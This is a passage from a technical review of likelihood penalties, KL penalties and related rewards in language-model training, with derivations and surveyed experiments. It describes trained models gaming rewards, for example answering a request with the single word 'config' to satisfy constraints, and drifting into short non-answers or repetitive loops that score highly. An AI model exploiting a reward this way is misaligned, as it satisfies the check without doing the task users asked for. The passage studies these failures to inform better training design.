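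Intrinsic dimension applies to text only by analogy. Kamkari and colleagues estimate it by checking how a model responds to very small changes in an image, but replacing one token with another is never a very small change. The nearest equivalent in text is the number of possible wordings, which explained why the earlier blank form was so probable.

Le Lan and Dinh note that tokenisation leaves a related problem, because arbitrary choices about which texts count as the same change their probabilities. Averaging the log-likelihood per token adds another problem. Suppose two models both assign a sentence a log-likelihood of −30 nats, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 30. The means are −1.5 and −1.0, so a penalty on the mean would treat the sentence differently under the two models, while a penalty on the total would not. The image studies mostly avoid the choice between total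 and mean because every image in a comparison has the same size.

Images and text differ most in what the training data contains. We can reasonably assume that CIFAR-10's source would never produce a house number, so some error in the model is probably needed to explain the result. (Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical even of this, since adding slight noise to the images is enough to make the two sources overlap.) Text from the web does contain loops, blank forms and spam, and by the contamination argument, a language model can give them high likelihoods without any error. The entropy explanation is therefore stronger for text than for images, and estimation error is less essential.

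### Perplexity as a detector of unfamiliar text

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared language-model likelihood with calibration, which uses a classifier's confidence in its own answer, on 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar English datasets. They distinguished background shift, such as a change of genre, from semantic shift, a change in the content relevant to the task, such as the appearance of a new category.

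Likelihood was consistently better than calibration at detecting background shift and worse at detecting semantic shift. Neither method generally worked on challenge datasets, which researchers build to expose weaknesses in models. A likelihood penalty may therefore be better at detecting an odd style than ordinary wording with the wrong content. Stock answers, for example, use ordinary wording but have little useful content. This is an inference, because the study tested inputs to classifiers, not replies written for a reward.

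*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) is closer to reward learning because it deals with generated text. It examines when a summarising or translation system should withhold output that is likely to be poor. Perplexity was a reasonable guide to output quality when the inputs resembled the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, where this safeguard matters most, combining perplexity with a score based on the model's internal representations worked much better than perplexity alone.

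Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows that perplexity is useless. They support a weaker form of premise 2, in which unfamiliar text often has a low likelihood but some kinds reliably do not. Repetitive text is one of the clearest exceptions, as shown by Xu and colleagues' repeated strings of random tokens and by the looping replies from Qwen3-1.7B, a much newer model.

### Unfamiliar data that an optimiser looks for

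Nalisnick and colleagues used common datasets, such as the house numbers, and contrast them with adversarial inputs, which someone alters on purpose to cause a mistake. Their result shows that premise 2 can fail even when nobody tries to break it. Reward learning adds pressure to break it, even if unintentionally, because training makes high-scoring replies more common.

AUROC measures a detector's average performance on a fixed set of inputs. An AUROC of 0.95 may be good enough for filtering photographs, but some unfamiliar inputs will still score as more normal than some familiar ones. If text has similar exceptions that also get a high reward, a model in training can learn to produce mostly those. The original AUROC would then be a poor measure of how well the detector works on the model's replies.

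Zhang and colleagues prove that no test on single items can beat guessing against every possible unfamiliar source, a result that matters more in this setting. For a test based on likelihood, one can show this by taking a group of equally probable items and building a new source that produces only some of them, with the same total probability the original gave the whole group. The new source differs from the original, but its likelihoods have exactly the same distribution. A source that always gives sixty heads followed by forty tails would pass in this way. A developer filtering images can hope that such a source never turns up, but training on a reward may create one.

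However, the reward also limits which texts the optimiser can exploit. A reply needs a good reward score as well as a high likelihood, and many highly probable texts would score poorly on the reward. The image studies involved no such reward, so they cannot predict how often reward learning will go wrong. They do indicate what kind of output a likelihood term favours. A generator rewarded only for likelihood under Glow would score higher by producing flat colour than by producing any ordinary photograph.

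## Penalising low likelihood compared with penalising KL divergence

A KL penalty contains the same log-likelihood term as a likelihood penalty, so the two are easy to confuse. The KL penalty also has an entropy term, which rewards varied output and largely determines whether repetitive loops stay as rare as they are in the base model's samples.

### One objective with two weights

Training adjusts a distribution π, which gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a probability. A general objective that covers both penalties is

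$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + a\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)] + t\,H(\pi)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ is the average over replies sampled from the trained model, and *H*(π) is that model's entropy over whole replies. The weight *a* rewards replies that are probable under the base model, and *t* rewards variety. When *t* = 0, the formula is the plain likelihood penalty, with *a* in place of the earlier λ.

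The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which splits into the same two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)]$$

Subtracting *b* times the divergence adds both terms with the same weight, so a KL penalty is the case *a* = *t* = *b*. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the terms separate weights to get more varied output than equal weights allow.

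### The best distribution under the objective

For any *t* above zero, the objective has an exact solution. Define a distribution

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{a/t}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{t}\right)$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by *t* gives

$$r(x,y) + a\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) = t\log q(y\mid x) + t\log Z$$

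The left side is what the objective averages, apart from the entropy. Substituting the right side gives

$$J(\pi) = t\log Z - t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals *q* and positive otherwise, so *q* is the best distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for equal weights.

With equal weights the exponent is 1, and the optimum is the base model's distribution multiplied by exp(*r*/*b*) and rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that two replies with the same reward keep the probability ratio they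 had in the base model, whatever the value of *b*.

With *t* = 0, the objective is the average of *r* + *a* log *p*, and putting all the probability on the text with the highest score maximises it. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It happens without a penalty too, even if the reward is perfect. A likelihood penalty changes which text scores highest but does not prevent the collapse.

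When *t* is above zero but smaller than *a*, the exponent is greater than 1, which sharpens the base distribution. For example, if *a* is twice *t* and two texts have equal rewards, a text that was 1,000 times as probable as the other becomes a million times as probable.

The Bayesian view also helps explain the failure in the Qwen experiment. Yoon and colleagues used Bayes' rule to look for the single reply with the highest posterior probability, which corresponds to *t* = 0. A KL penalty of weight 1 with the same prior and likelihood would have targeted the whole posterior distribution, in which a loop can be the most probable reply and still almost never appear.

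### A loop among ordinary answers

Suppose a prompt has about e¹⁵⁰ ordinary answers, each with a log-likelihood of −150 nats, so that together they have nearly all the probability. The prompt also has one answer that loops, with a log-likelihood of −20 nats, or a probability of about 2 in a billion. All the answers get the same reward.

The plain likelihood penalty is 130 nats lower for the loop than for any ordinary answer, so the best model under it always produces the loop. Under a KL penalty, the best model is the base model, and the loop keeps its probability of 2 in a billion. The loop is still far more probable than any single ordinary answer, so the KL penalty keeps the degenerate mode rare but does not remove it.

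For other weights, the ratio of the loop's probability to the total for the ordinary answers is

$$\frac{e^{-20a/t}}{e^{150}\,e^{-150a/t}} = e^{130a/t-150}$$

The loop takes over, meaning that it gets more than half the probability, once *a*/*t* exceeds 150/130, or about 1.15.

| *a*/*t* | Probability of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL penalty) | 0.0000002% |
| 1.05 | 0.0001% |
| 1.1 | 0.09% |
| 1.15 | 38% |
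| 1.2 | 99.8% |

Real answers vary in likelihood, which moves the threshold a little. If the ordinary answers' log-likelihoods followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 nats, the threshold would be about 1.17.

A developer could cross this threshold by adding a likelihood bonus to an existing KL penalty, perhaps as an extra precaution. If the KL penalty has weight *b* and the bonus has weight λ, then *a* = *b* + λ and *t* = *b*, so the loop takes over when λ exceeds about 0.15*b*. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for *b*. At *b* = 0.05, a bonus weight of only 0.008 would be enough.

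An entropy bonus could in principle offset the likelihood penalty, but Slocum and colleagues note that the entropy bonuses common in reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they use. A likelihood penalty with an entropy bonus of the usual size would therefore still be well past the threshold.

Making *t* larger than *a* risks the opposite failure, gibberish. Suppose there are also e¹⁰⁰⁰ gibberish texts at −1,020 nats each, which together are as rare as the loop. By the same calculation, they take over once *a*/*t* falls below about 0.98, which in theory leaves only a narrow safe range around equal weights. In practice, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with *t* at twice *a* and got more varied stories that were still mostly readable. They trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the model probably never came close to the optimum that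 the formula describes.

### How the KL penalty acts during training

Korbak and colleagues also write the KL penalty as an adjustment to the reward of each reply:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,\big(\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big)$$

Without the last term, which changes as the model trains, the adjustment would be a likelihood penalty. The model usually starts training identical to the frozen one, so the adjustment is initially zero for every reply, including the loop and the ordinary answers.

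If training then raises the loop's probability to one half, the loop's adjustment becomes −19.3*b*. Each ordinary answer is now half as probable and gets +0.7*b*. The gap of 20*b* pushes the model back towards ordinary answers. A likelihood penalty doesn't correct the model this way, because the loop keeps its lead of 130 nats however often the model produces it.

Whether a training run applies this correction depends on how its code estimates the KL divergence. Summing over all possible replies is infeasible, so programs estimate the divergence from samples, token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines four common ways of doing this. Only one, which subtracts the log-ratio from the reward as in the formula above, on average changes the model in the same direction as the true KL penalty would.

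Developers can instead put the same log-ratio directly into the loss, the quantity that training software differentiates. The log-ratio then has no effect on average, because the derivative of the frozen model's log-likelihood is zero and the derivatives of log π average to zero over the model's own samples. Training with this version was unstable in tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, puts a different estimate in the loss. That version trained stably but also does not optimise the intended objective. A run with a "KL penalty" in its settings may therefore not be training towards the optimum derived above.

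### When the reward favours the loop

So far the loop has had no advantage in reward. If its reward is *D* points higher than that of the ordinary answers, a KL penalty of weight *b* makes its probability relative to theirs

$$e^{D/b-20}$$

The loop takes over when *D* exceeds 20*b*. The change is abrupt, from a probability of 0.7% at 15*b* to 99.3% at 25*b*. For any pair of weights, the condition is

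$$D > 150t - 130a$$

The first term on the right comes from the number of ordinary answers, and the second from how much more likely the loop is than an ordinary answer. The table gives the threshold for three combinations.

| Penalty | The loop takes over if its reward is |
|---|---|
| KL penalty of weight 0.05 | more than 1 point higher |
| Likelihood penalty of weight 0.05 | less than 6.5 points lower, or higher |
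| Both together | less than 5.5 points lower, or higher |

So a KL penalty is much safer than a penalty on low likelihood when the reward treats loops and ordinary answers alike or prefers the answers, but it gives limited protection when the reward favours loops. At the top of the usual range, *b* = 0.1, the loop needs a reward lead of 2 points, or a predicted preference of 88%. At *b* = 0.01, it needs only 0.2 points, or a predicted preference of 55%, which is well within the error of a learned reward.

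Small leads matter this much because a given difference in reward multiplies the ratio of two replies' probabilities by a fixed factor, which is very large when *b* is small. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two replies that are equally probable in the base model, where 80% of people prefer one to the other. With *b* = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the preferred reply 99.9999% of the time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, as *b* shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the base model.

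*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL optimum gives every possible action some probability, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because that probability can be tiny. If the loop's reward is 40*b* higher than that of the ordinary answers, those answers keep a combined probability of 2 in a billion, so users would almost never see one.

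Some methods instead penalise the divergence of the base model from the trained one, which is averaged over the base model's replies. This reversed penalty mainly discourages the trained model from dropping replies that the base model often gives, so it does little to prevent a rare reply from becoming common. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that, under the reversed penalty, the loop would have at least half the probability once its lead reached 2*b*, a tenth of the lead it needs under the usual penalty.

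### A charge for classes of replies

A single ordinary answer has a log-likelihood of −150, yet the KL penalty does not discourage it. What matters is how much probability the trained model moves from one class of replies to another. Let *S* be any class, such as replies in verse, with total probability *P* under the base model and *s* under the trained model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses an exact split of the divergence, which for two classes is

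$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = s\log\frac{s}{P} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-P} + \text{terms within each class}$$

The terms within each class are zero if the trained model keeps the base model's relative probabilities within that class. In that case, a trained model that gives only replies in *S* has a KL divergence of log(1/*P*) from the base model, however improbable each reply in *S* is. The table uses the same prompt as before, and the shares in its first two rows are invented.

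| The trained model produces only | Share under the base model | KL divergence (nats) | Log-likelihood of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers that open with a greeting | 50% | 0.7 | −150 |
| Ordinary answers in verse | 1% | 4.6 | −150 |
| The loop | 2 in a billion | 20 | −20 |
| One particular ordinary answer | 7 in 10⁶⁶ | 150 | −150 |

Under a likelihood penalty, the first, second and fourth rows score equally, and the loop scores far higher. The KL penalty is small for a change of style and largest for repeating one fixed answer.

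This also means that the threshold of 20*b* is too high if there are many loops. If there are e¹² of them (about 160,000), each with a log-probability of −20 nats, their total log-probability is −8 nats, and a reward that favours them all equally needs a lead of only 8*b*. Always producing a fault that already appears in 5% of the base model's replies adds only 3 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.15 points at *b* = 0.05. The KL penalty can therefore do little about bad habits that the base model already has. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty can also permit some behaviour that the people a base model imitates would never show.

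### Choosing one reply among samples

The two penalties are equivalent when a system chooses one finished reply, because a single fixed reply has no entropy, so the entropy term is zero whatever its weight. The KL penalty that Jinnai and colleagues added to best-of-N therefore reduced to a penalty on low likelihood. If the weight on likelihood is large enough, the rule picks the most probable sample. The exact search that returned empty translations also looked for the most probable output, but this rule chooses only among the replies that the model sampled.

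The penalty does not measure how far the whole procedure strays from the base model. The procedure can output a reply only if it is among the *N* samples, so the reply's chance of being chosen is at most *N* times its base probability. The KL divergence of the whole procedure is therefore at most log *N*, or 4.9 nats for 128 plain samples. By contrast, Jinnai and colleagues reported divergences of at least 627 for single responses.

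Sampling also almost never produces the loop, which has a less than 3 in 10 million chance of appearing among 128 samples. A stock reply such as "I don't know" is a more realistic danger. If it makes up 2% of replies, it appears at least once in 128 samples about 92% of the time. Its log-likelihood is −3.9, so at a weight of 0.05 it scores 7.3 points more than an ordinary answer with a log-likelihood of −150.

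### Total and mean log-likelihood

Everything so far has used the total log-likelihood, as the KL divergence does. Many likelihood rewards use the mean per token instead, which favours different replies. In the next table, the ordinary answer has 100 tokens at −1.5 nats each. The loop is a ten-token phrase with a total log-likelihood of −15 nats, followed by 500 repeated tokens at −0.01 nats each.

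| Reply | Tokens | Total (nats) | Mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, with only the end marker | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| One-sentence answer | 10 | −15 | −1.5 |
| Ordinary answer | 100 | −150 | −1.5 |
| Loop | 510 | −20 | −0.04 |

The empty reply has the best total and the ordinary answer has the worst. Each extra token of ordinary prose adds 1.5 nats of penalty, so at a weight of 0.01, extending an answer from 100 to 300 tokens lowers the reward by 3 points. The extra detail has to be very valuable to make up for that.

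The empty reply has the lowest mean log-likelihood per token, and the loop has the highest. A model can also raise the mean by padding a good answer. Adding 400 repeated tokens at −0.01 each to the ordinary answer raises its mean from −1.5 to −0.31, and the reward may not fall much if it mostly depends on the useful part.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list methods that reward a model for its own confidence, including one that uses the mean log-probability and one that uses the raw probability of the whole reply. The raw probability favours short replies even more strongly than the mean does. It is about 3 in 10 million for the one-sentence answer and 7 in 10⁶⁶, effectively zero, for the ordinary answer. He, Zuo and colleagues conclude that all these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution.

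A KL penalty does not favour short replies at the start of training, because the log-ratio is zero whatever the length, but it can do so later. If training produces an average divergence of 0.05 nats per token, the total is 5 nats for a 100-token reply and 25 nats for a 500-token reply.

An entropy bonus cannot turn a mean log-likelihood term into a KL penalty when replies differ in length. For a reply of *n* tokens, a weight of *a* on the mean equals a weight of *a*/*n* on the total. The entropy weight would have to be *a*/100 for the ordinary answer and *a*/510 for the loop, but the objective has only one entropy weight.

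The entropy term can cause the same confusion. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of a whole response, which adds up over its tokens, from the average entropy per token. For the ordinary answers, these are 150 nats and 1.5 nats. A developer who combines the total log-likelihood with a bonus on average token entropy, using equal weights, would reward variety only about a hundredth as much as a KL penalty does.

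## Experiments that reward likelihood during training and selection

Few researchers have put a plain likelihood term into a reward and reported the results. The most direct test is the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, in which a likelihood bonus led to long, repetitive replies. In related experiments, researchers reward a model for confidence in its own text, use likelihood to choose among finished samples, or raise the likelihood of answers that people preferred. Favouring probable text improved results in some of these experiments, mostly on reasoning problems.

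### A likelihood bonus for following instructions

Yoon and colleagues trained models on 95,373 requests, each with one to five constraints that a program can check. The reward was the share of constraints a reply satisfied, whether or not it answered the request. In one test, a model trained on this reward was asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, and it replied with the single word "config".

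Large commercial models can fail in the same way. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the team added that the reply must contain exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the numbers 0 to 4 and scored 2.00.

Such replies are improbable as answers to the request, so likelihood looks like a good way to detect them. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on the constraints alone, its replies shrank from 485 to 152 tokens and their mean log-likelihood fell from −1.50 to −5.91 nats per token. The team computed this likelihood from the request without its constraints, since a model that had seen the constraints would assign a higher likelihood to a one-word reply. In this run, the bad replies were the improbable ones, which is the assumption behind a likelihood penalty.

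The bonus was 0.1 times the exponential of the mean log-likelihood, for any reply that satisfied at least one constraint. This is small compared with the reward for satisfying constraints, since even one out of five is worth 0.2. Going by the averages, switching from an ordinary reply to a repetitive one raised the bonus only from about 0.02 to 0.05. But the training algorithm, GRPO, scores each reply relative to the others written for the same prompt. If all eight replies satisfy the same constraints, only the bonus determines which ones training reinforces.

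The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The last three rows concern the team's remedy.

| Training reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | Mean log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Constraints and likelihood band | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
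| Band without its ceiling | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Band without its floor | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |

The bonus corrected the fall in likelihood but left quality slightly lower than with the constraints alone. It replaced terse non-answers with repetitive ones. The result comes from one small model, one weight and a bonus on the mean, so it does not show how often a likelihood term fails this badly.

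### A band in place of a bonus

The remedy, CALIF, rewards likelihood only between a floor and a ceiling. The floor, described earlier, comes from the original model's answer to the full request, and the ceiling comes in the same way from that model's answer to the request without the constraints.

| Mean log-likelihood of a new reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the floor | Share of constraints satisfied |
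| Between the floor and the ceiling | The same share, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above the ceiling | Zero |

Yoon and colleagues assume that the original model already answers the bare request well, so a reply doesn't need to be more probable than that answer. If the floor is above the ceiling, no reply can earn the bonus, but replies at or below the ceiling still keep their points for meeting the constraints.

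The ceiling is strict because it comes from a single random reply. If the original model answered the bare request again, the new reply's likelihood would exceed the ceiling about half the time, and the reply would earn nothing. Constraints usually lower likelihood, which leaves more room below the ceiling in practice, but the rule can still withhold all reward from a good but predictable answer.

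Removing either limit lowered quality. Without the floor, the model went back to terse replies. The run without the ceiling is more informative about likelihood penalties because it resembles the simple cut-off that some developers prefer to a weighted term. This run did not reward likelihood above the floor, but likelihood still rose, replies grew to 780 tokens and quality fell by 0.47 points. The bonus caused a much larger loss, but this result suggests that a cut-off on low likelihood alone does not keep text normal.

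Estimating the limits from eight replies of each kind, and making the band slightly narrower or wider, changed little, with quality staying at 4.04 and 4.00. The band also worked in larger models. Across five setups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training on constraints alone raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% but cut quality from 4.51 to 2.96. With the band, satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality was 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half as large with the band, although some of the gain without it came from useless replies like "config".

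A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for the band. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the constraints alone with KL weights from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality returned to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.0%, barely above the original model's 22.2%. This is probably because the penalty compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the full request, including the constraints. The original model usually fails those constraints, so staying close to it preserves its failures along with its good answers. Shah and colleagues showed that GRPO's version of the penalty does not optimise the intended KL objective, so the experiment compares the band with common practice, not with the theoretical optimum. The band still largely preserved quality without any KL penalty.

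An AI judge can replace the band, but it takes more compute. When the bonus depended on a 30-billion-parameter judge's score, quality was somewhat higher than with the band in both models tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95). That judge had an advantage because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation. The band did better on most of the other measures.

### Rewarding a model's own confidence

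He, Zuo and colleagues compared five rewards computed from the model's own output, without correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | A more probable reply | Very short replies |
| Mean log-probability per token | More probable tokens on average | Repetition |
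| Low entropy per token | More certain predictions on average | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Predictions further from an even spread over the vocabulary | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Giving the same final answer as most other samples | Slow decline |

In the first two rows, training produced what the arithmetic of totals and means predicts. The second reward used by He, Zuo and colleagues, an average of the log-probability, led to repetition, although they suggest that averaging would probably remove the bias towards short replies.

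Self-certainty is the average KL divergence of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary from the model's prediction. It depends on the shape of each prediction, not on which token the model picks. He, Zuo and colleagues think this makes it a gentler pressure than raising probability directly.

Majority voting has a clearer advantage, because every reply that ends in the most common answer gets the same reward, however predictable its wording. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the majority answer never changes, the team proved that training ends with a model that always gives that answer but keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among the ways of reaching it. A repetitive reply therefore gains nothing from being easy to predict. However, the majority can be wrong. If 40% of replies answer 12 and the rest are split among many other numbers, then with a KL weight of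 0.5, the optimum for this reward multiplies the odds of 12 by e², which raises its share to 83% whether or not 12 is correct.

These experiments score replies with the model being trained, whereas a likelihood penalty uses a frozen model. The average log-probability that a model gives its own replies is its negative entropy, so the reward reaches its maximum of zero when the model always writes the same reply, whether that is a magazine essay or a repetitive loop. Under a frozen model, the essay keeps its low likelihood however often the trained model writes it, and the loop still scores higher. Training on a model's own confidence tends to end in repetition or brevity because such texts are easy to reach from where the model starts, and each step makes them more probable. The eventual collapse is therefore only indirect evidence about training with a frozen scorer. The early stages are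 closer to that case, because the model starts out identical to a frozen copy of itself.

These rewards helped early in training. For a while, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every setting led to a decline, and even the most stable one tested collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

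*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programming problems. Between steps 10 and 100, every certainty-based reward cut average reply length from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. A measure of repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. Ordinary GRPO training kept repetition at 0.002 and replies at about 5,300 tokens. Because the repetitive replies were also short, a developer who checks only for unusually long replies could miss the problem.

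### Choosing among finished samples

When likelihood is used only to choose among ordinary samples, no training pushes it to extremes, so repetitive loops are much less of a risk. The evidence suggests that a likelihood term still helps little in this setting.

Jinnai and colleagues sampled up to 128 replies per instruction from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and added the log-likelihood to the reward when choosing the best. They describe the improvement over plain best-of-N as marginal, and they saw none in most cases. One reason may be that a reply's log-probability is only weakly related to how close its meaning is to the centre of the samples. Using vectors that represent meaning, they found a correlation of 0.04 to 0.10 between log-probability and distance from the centre, depending on the method, so the more probable replies were, if anything, slightly further away. The correlation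 also varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of more than 0.2.

Ichihara and colleagues ran a broader test and got worse results. They used five reward models and three sets of prompts, and used a stronger reward model to check whether the chosen reply beat the one plain best-of-N would have chosen. A method that makes no difference scores 50%.

| Prompts | Win rates with a likelihood term, by reward model |
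|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 26.2% to 50.0% |
| Harmlessness | 40.4% to 50.0% |
| Helpfulness | 13.9% to 50.0% |

The likelihood term never beat plain best-of-N in any of the 15 combinations. Ichihara and colleagues chose its weight on separate prompts, and the best weight was always 0.0001, the smallest they tried. An even smaller weight, or none, might well have been better. The lowest win rates came from two reward models called SHP, probably because their scores cover a narrow range. For the question about Broadway actors, Jinnai and colleagues' samples from the same Mistral model differed in log-likelihood by more than 5,000 nats. At a weight of 0.0001, that changes the score by about half a point. The SHP models' scores run from 0 to 1, so a change of that size can easily override the reward.

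To find the cause, the same team compared log-probability with the stronger reward model's scores. The correlations were −0.22, 0.09 and −0.10 on the three sets of prompts, so more probable replies were not better. The correlations between log-probability and length were between −0.85 and −0.92, so on these samples the total log-likelihood mostly measured how short a reply was.

Ichihara and colleagues also replaced likelihood with a small penalty on short replies, which pushes in the opposite direction from the likelihood term. The penalty did slightly better than best-of-N, with win rates between 49.9% and 54.8%. This may partly reflect the judge, since reward models often favour longer text. Neither study tested the mean log-likelihood, which would remove most of the effect of length, so their results are evidence against using the total log-likelihood in particular.

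### Raising the likelihood of preferred answers

Some methods train a model directly on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, with no separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

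where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. Only the gap matters. If the preferred answer falls from −100 to −110 nats and the rejected one from −100 to −130, the loss improves although the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less probable. To prevent this, some developers, including the makers of Llama 3.1, add a term that rewards the likelihood of the preferred answer.

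In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping that likelihood high helps. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, varied the settings, and used a reward model to compare the models' answers with those of other models. The best results usually came at a moderate likelihood, and a curve that rises and then falls fitted the data about 25% better than a straight line. Adding the extra likelihood term made little difference to the results unless it changed the likelihood, in which case it could push the likelihood past the best level.

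The team attributes this result to diversity, since models that gave the preferred answers a somewhat lower likelihood wrote more varied text and did better on new prompts. When the likelihood was too low, the models began to choose irrelevant words or mix languages. The team suggests tracking the ten most probable next tokens during training. If their entropy or combined probability starts to fall, the likelihood of the preferred answers has probably dropped too far.

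On two sets of trivia-style factual questions, however, accuracy rose with the likelihood of the preferred answers. This fits the earlier evidence from translation and word inflection, where the most probable output was much more reliable when a task had few acceptable answers.

This study is weaker evidence against a likelihood penalty than its title may suggest. The preferred answers were written in advance and judged good, so training could not discover a repetitive loop and reward it. Much else changed along with likelihood during training, so it is hard to say that likelihood itself caused the rise and fall in quality. The results do undermine the assumption that raising the likelihood of good text is always better.

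### Where favouring probable text improves reasoning

The best evidence in favour of rewarding likelihood comes from work on sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability towards the outputs that were already most probable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, tested sharpening with the frozen model's total log-likelihood as the only reward. For each problem, they sampled 50 replies and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than greedy search. They also trained some models on the selected replies, and those models improved too, without using correct answers or an outside judge.

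In one of the tests, on mathematics problems with the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions had noticeably higher log-likelihoods than wrong ones. Length may explain some of the difference, because failed attempts can ramble and each extra token lowers the total log-likelihood. But the result is direct evidence that likelihood can carry information about quality, even when it is computed by the same frozen model that a likelihood penalty uses.

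Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went further and tried to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole reply to a power α and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

Sampling from the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with step A, which has a probability of 0.4 and one continuation, or step B, which has a probability of 0.6 split equally among three continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours B. The power distribution also gives A a weight of 0.16, but it gives B only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours A, which leads to the most probable complete solution.

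Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly for long replies, so Karan and Du approximated it. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It always keeps a sufficiently more probable version and sometimes keeps a less probable one. With α = 4, if the base model itself writes the new ending, the program has a 0.25% chance of keeping a version that is 2 nats less probable. After a fixed number of attempts, it moves on to the next block.

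On mathematics problems, the results were close to those of GRPO training, and they were better on some other tests, including programming. The sampler also beat GRPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, which consists of general requests without a single right answer, and its samples were more varied. *Power-SMC* (2026), which samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, matched or exceeded the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

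This success is surprising because, in the earlier example, a loop dominated the output once the exponent passed about 1.15. Karan and Du target an exponent of 4 for reasoning. Huang and colleagues' theory allows even higher values. With the log-likelihood as the reward and a KL penalty of weight *b*, the exponent is 1 + 1/*b*, or 11 at *b* = 0.1. If these methods reached their targets on open-ended prompts, the output could be mostly degenerate.

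Sharpening methods probably avoid repetitive loops because their search is weak. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such a loop, so 50 samples are unlikely to include one. The power sampler starts from ordinary text and makes a limited number of changes, so it tends to find a better version of a normal solution long before it finds a loop. Beam search in translation similarly worked well partly because it missed the most probable output.

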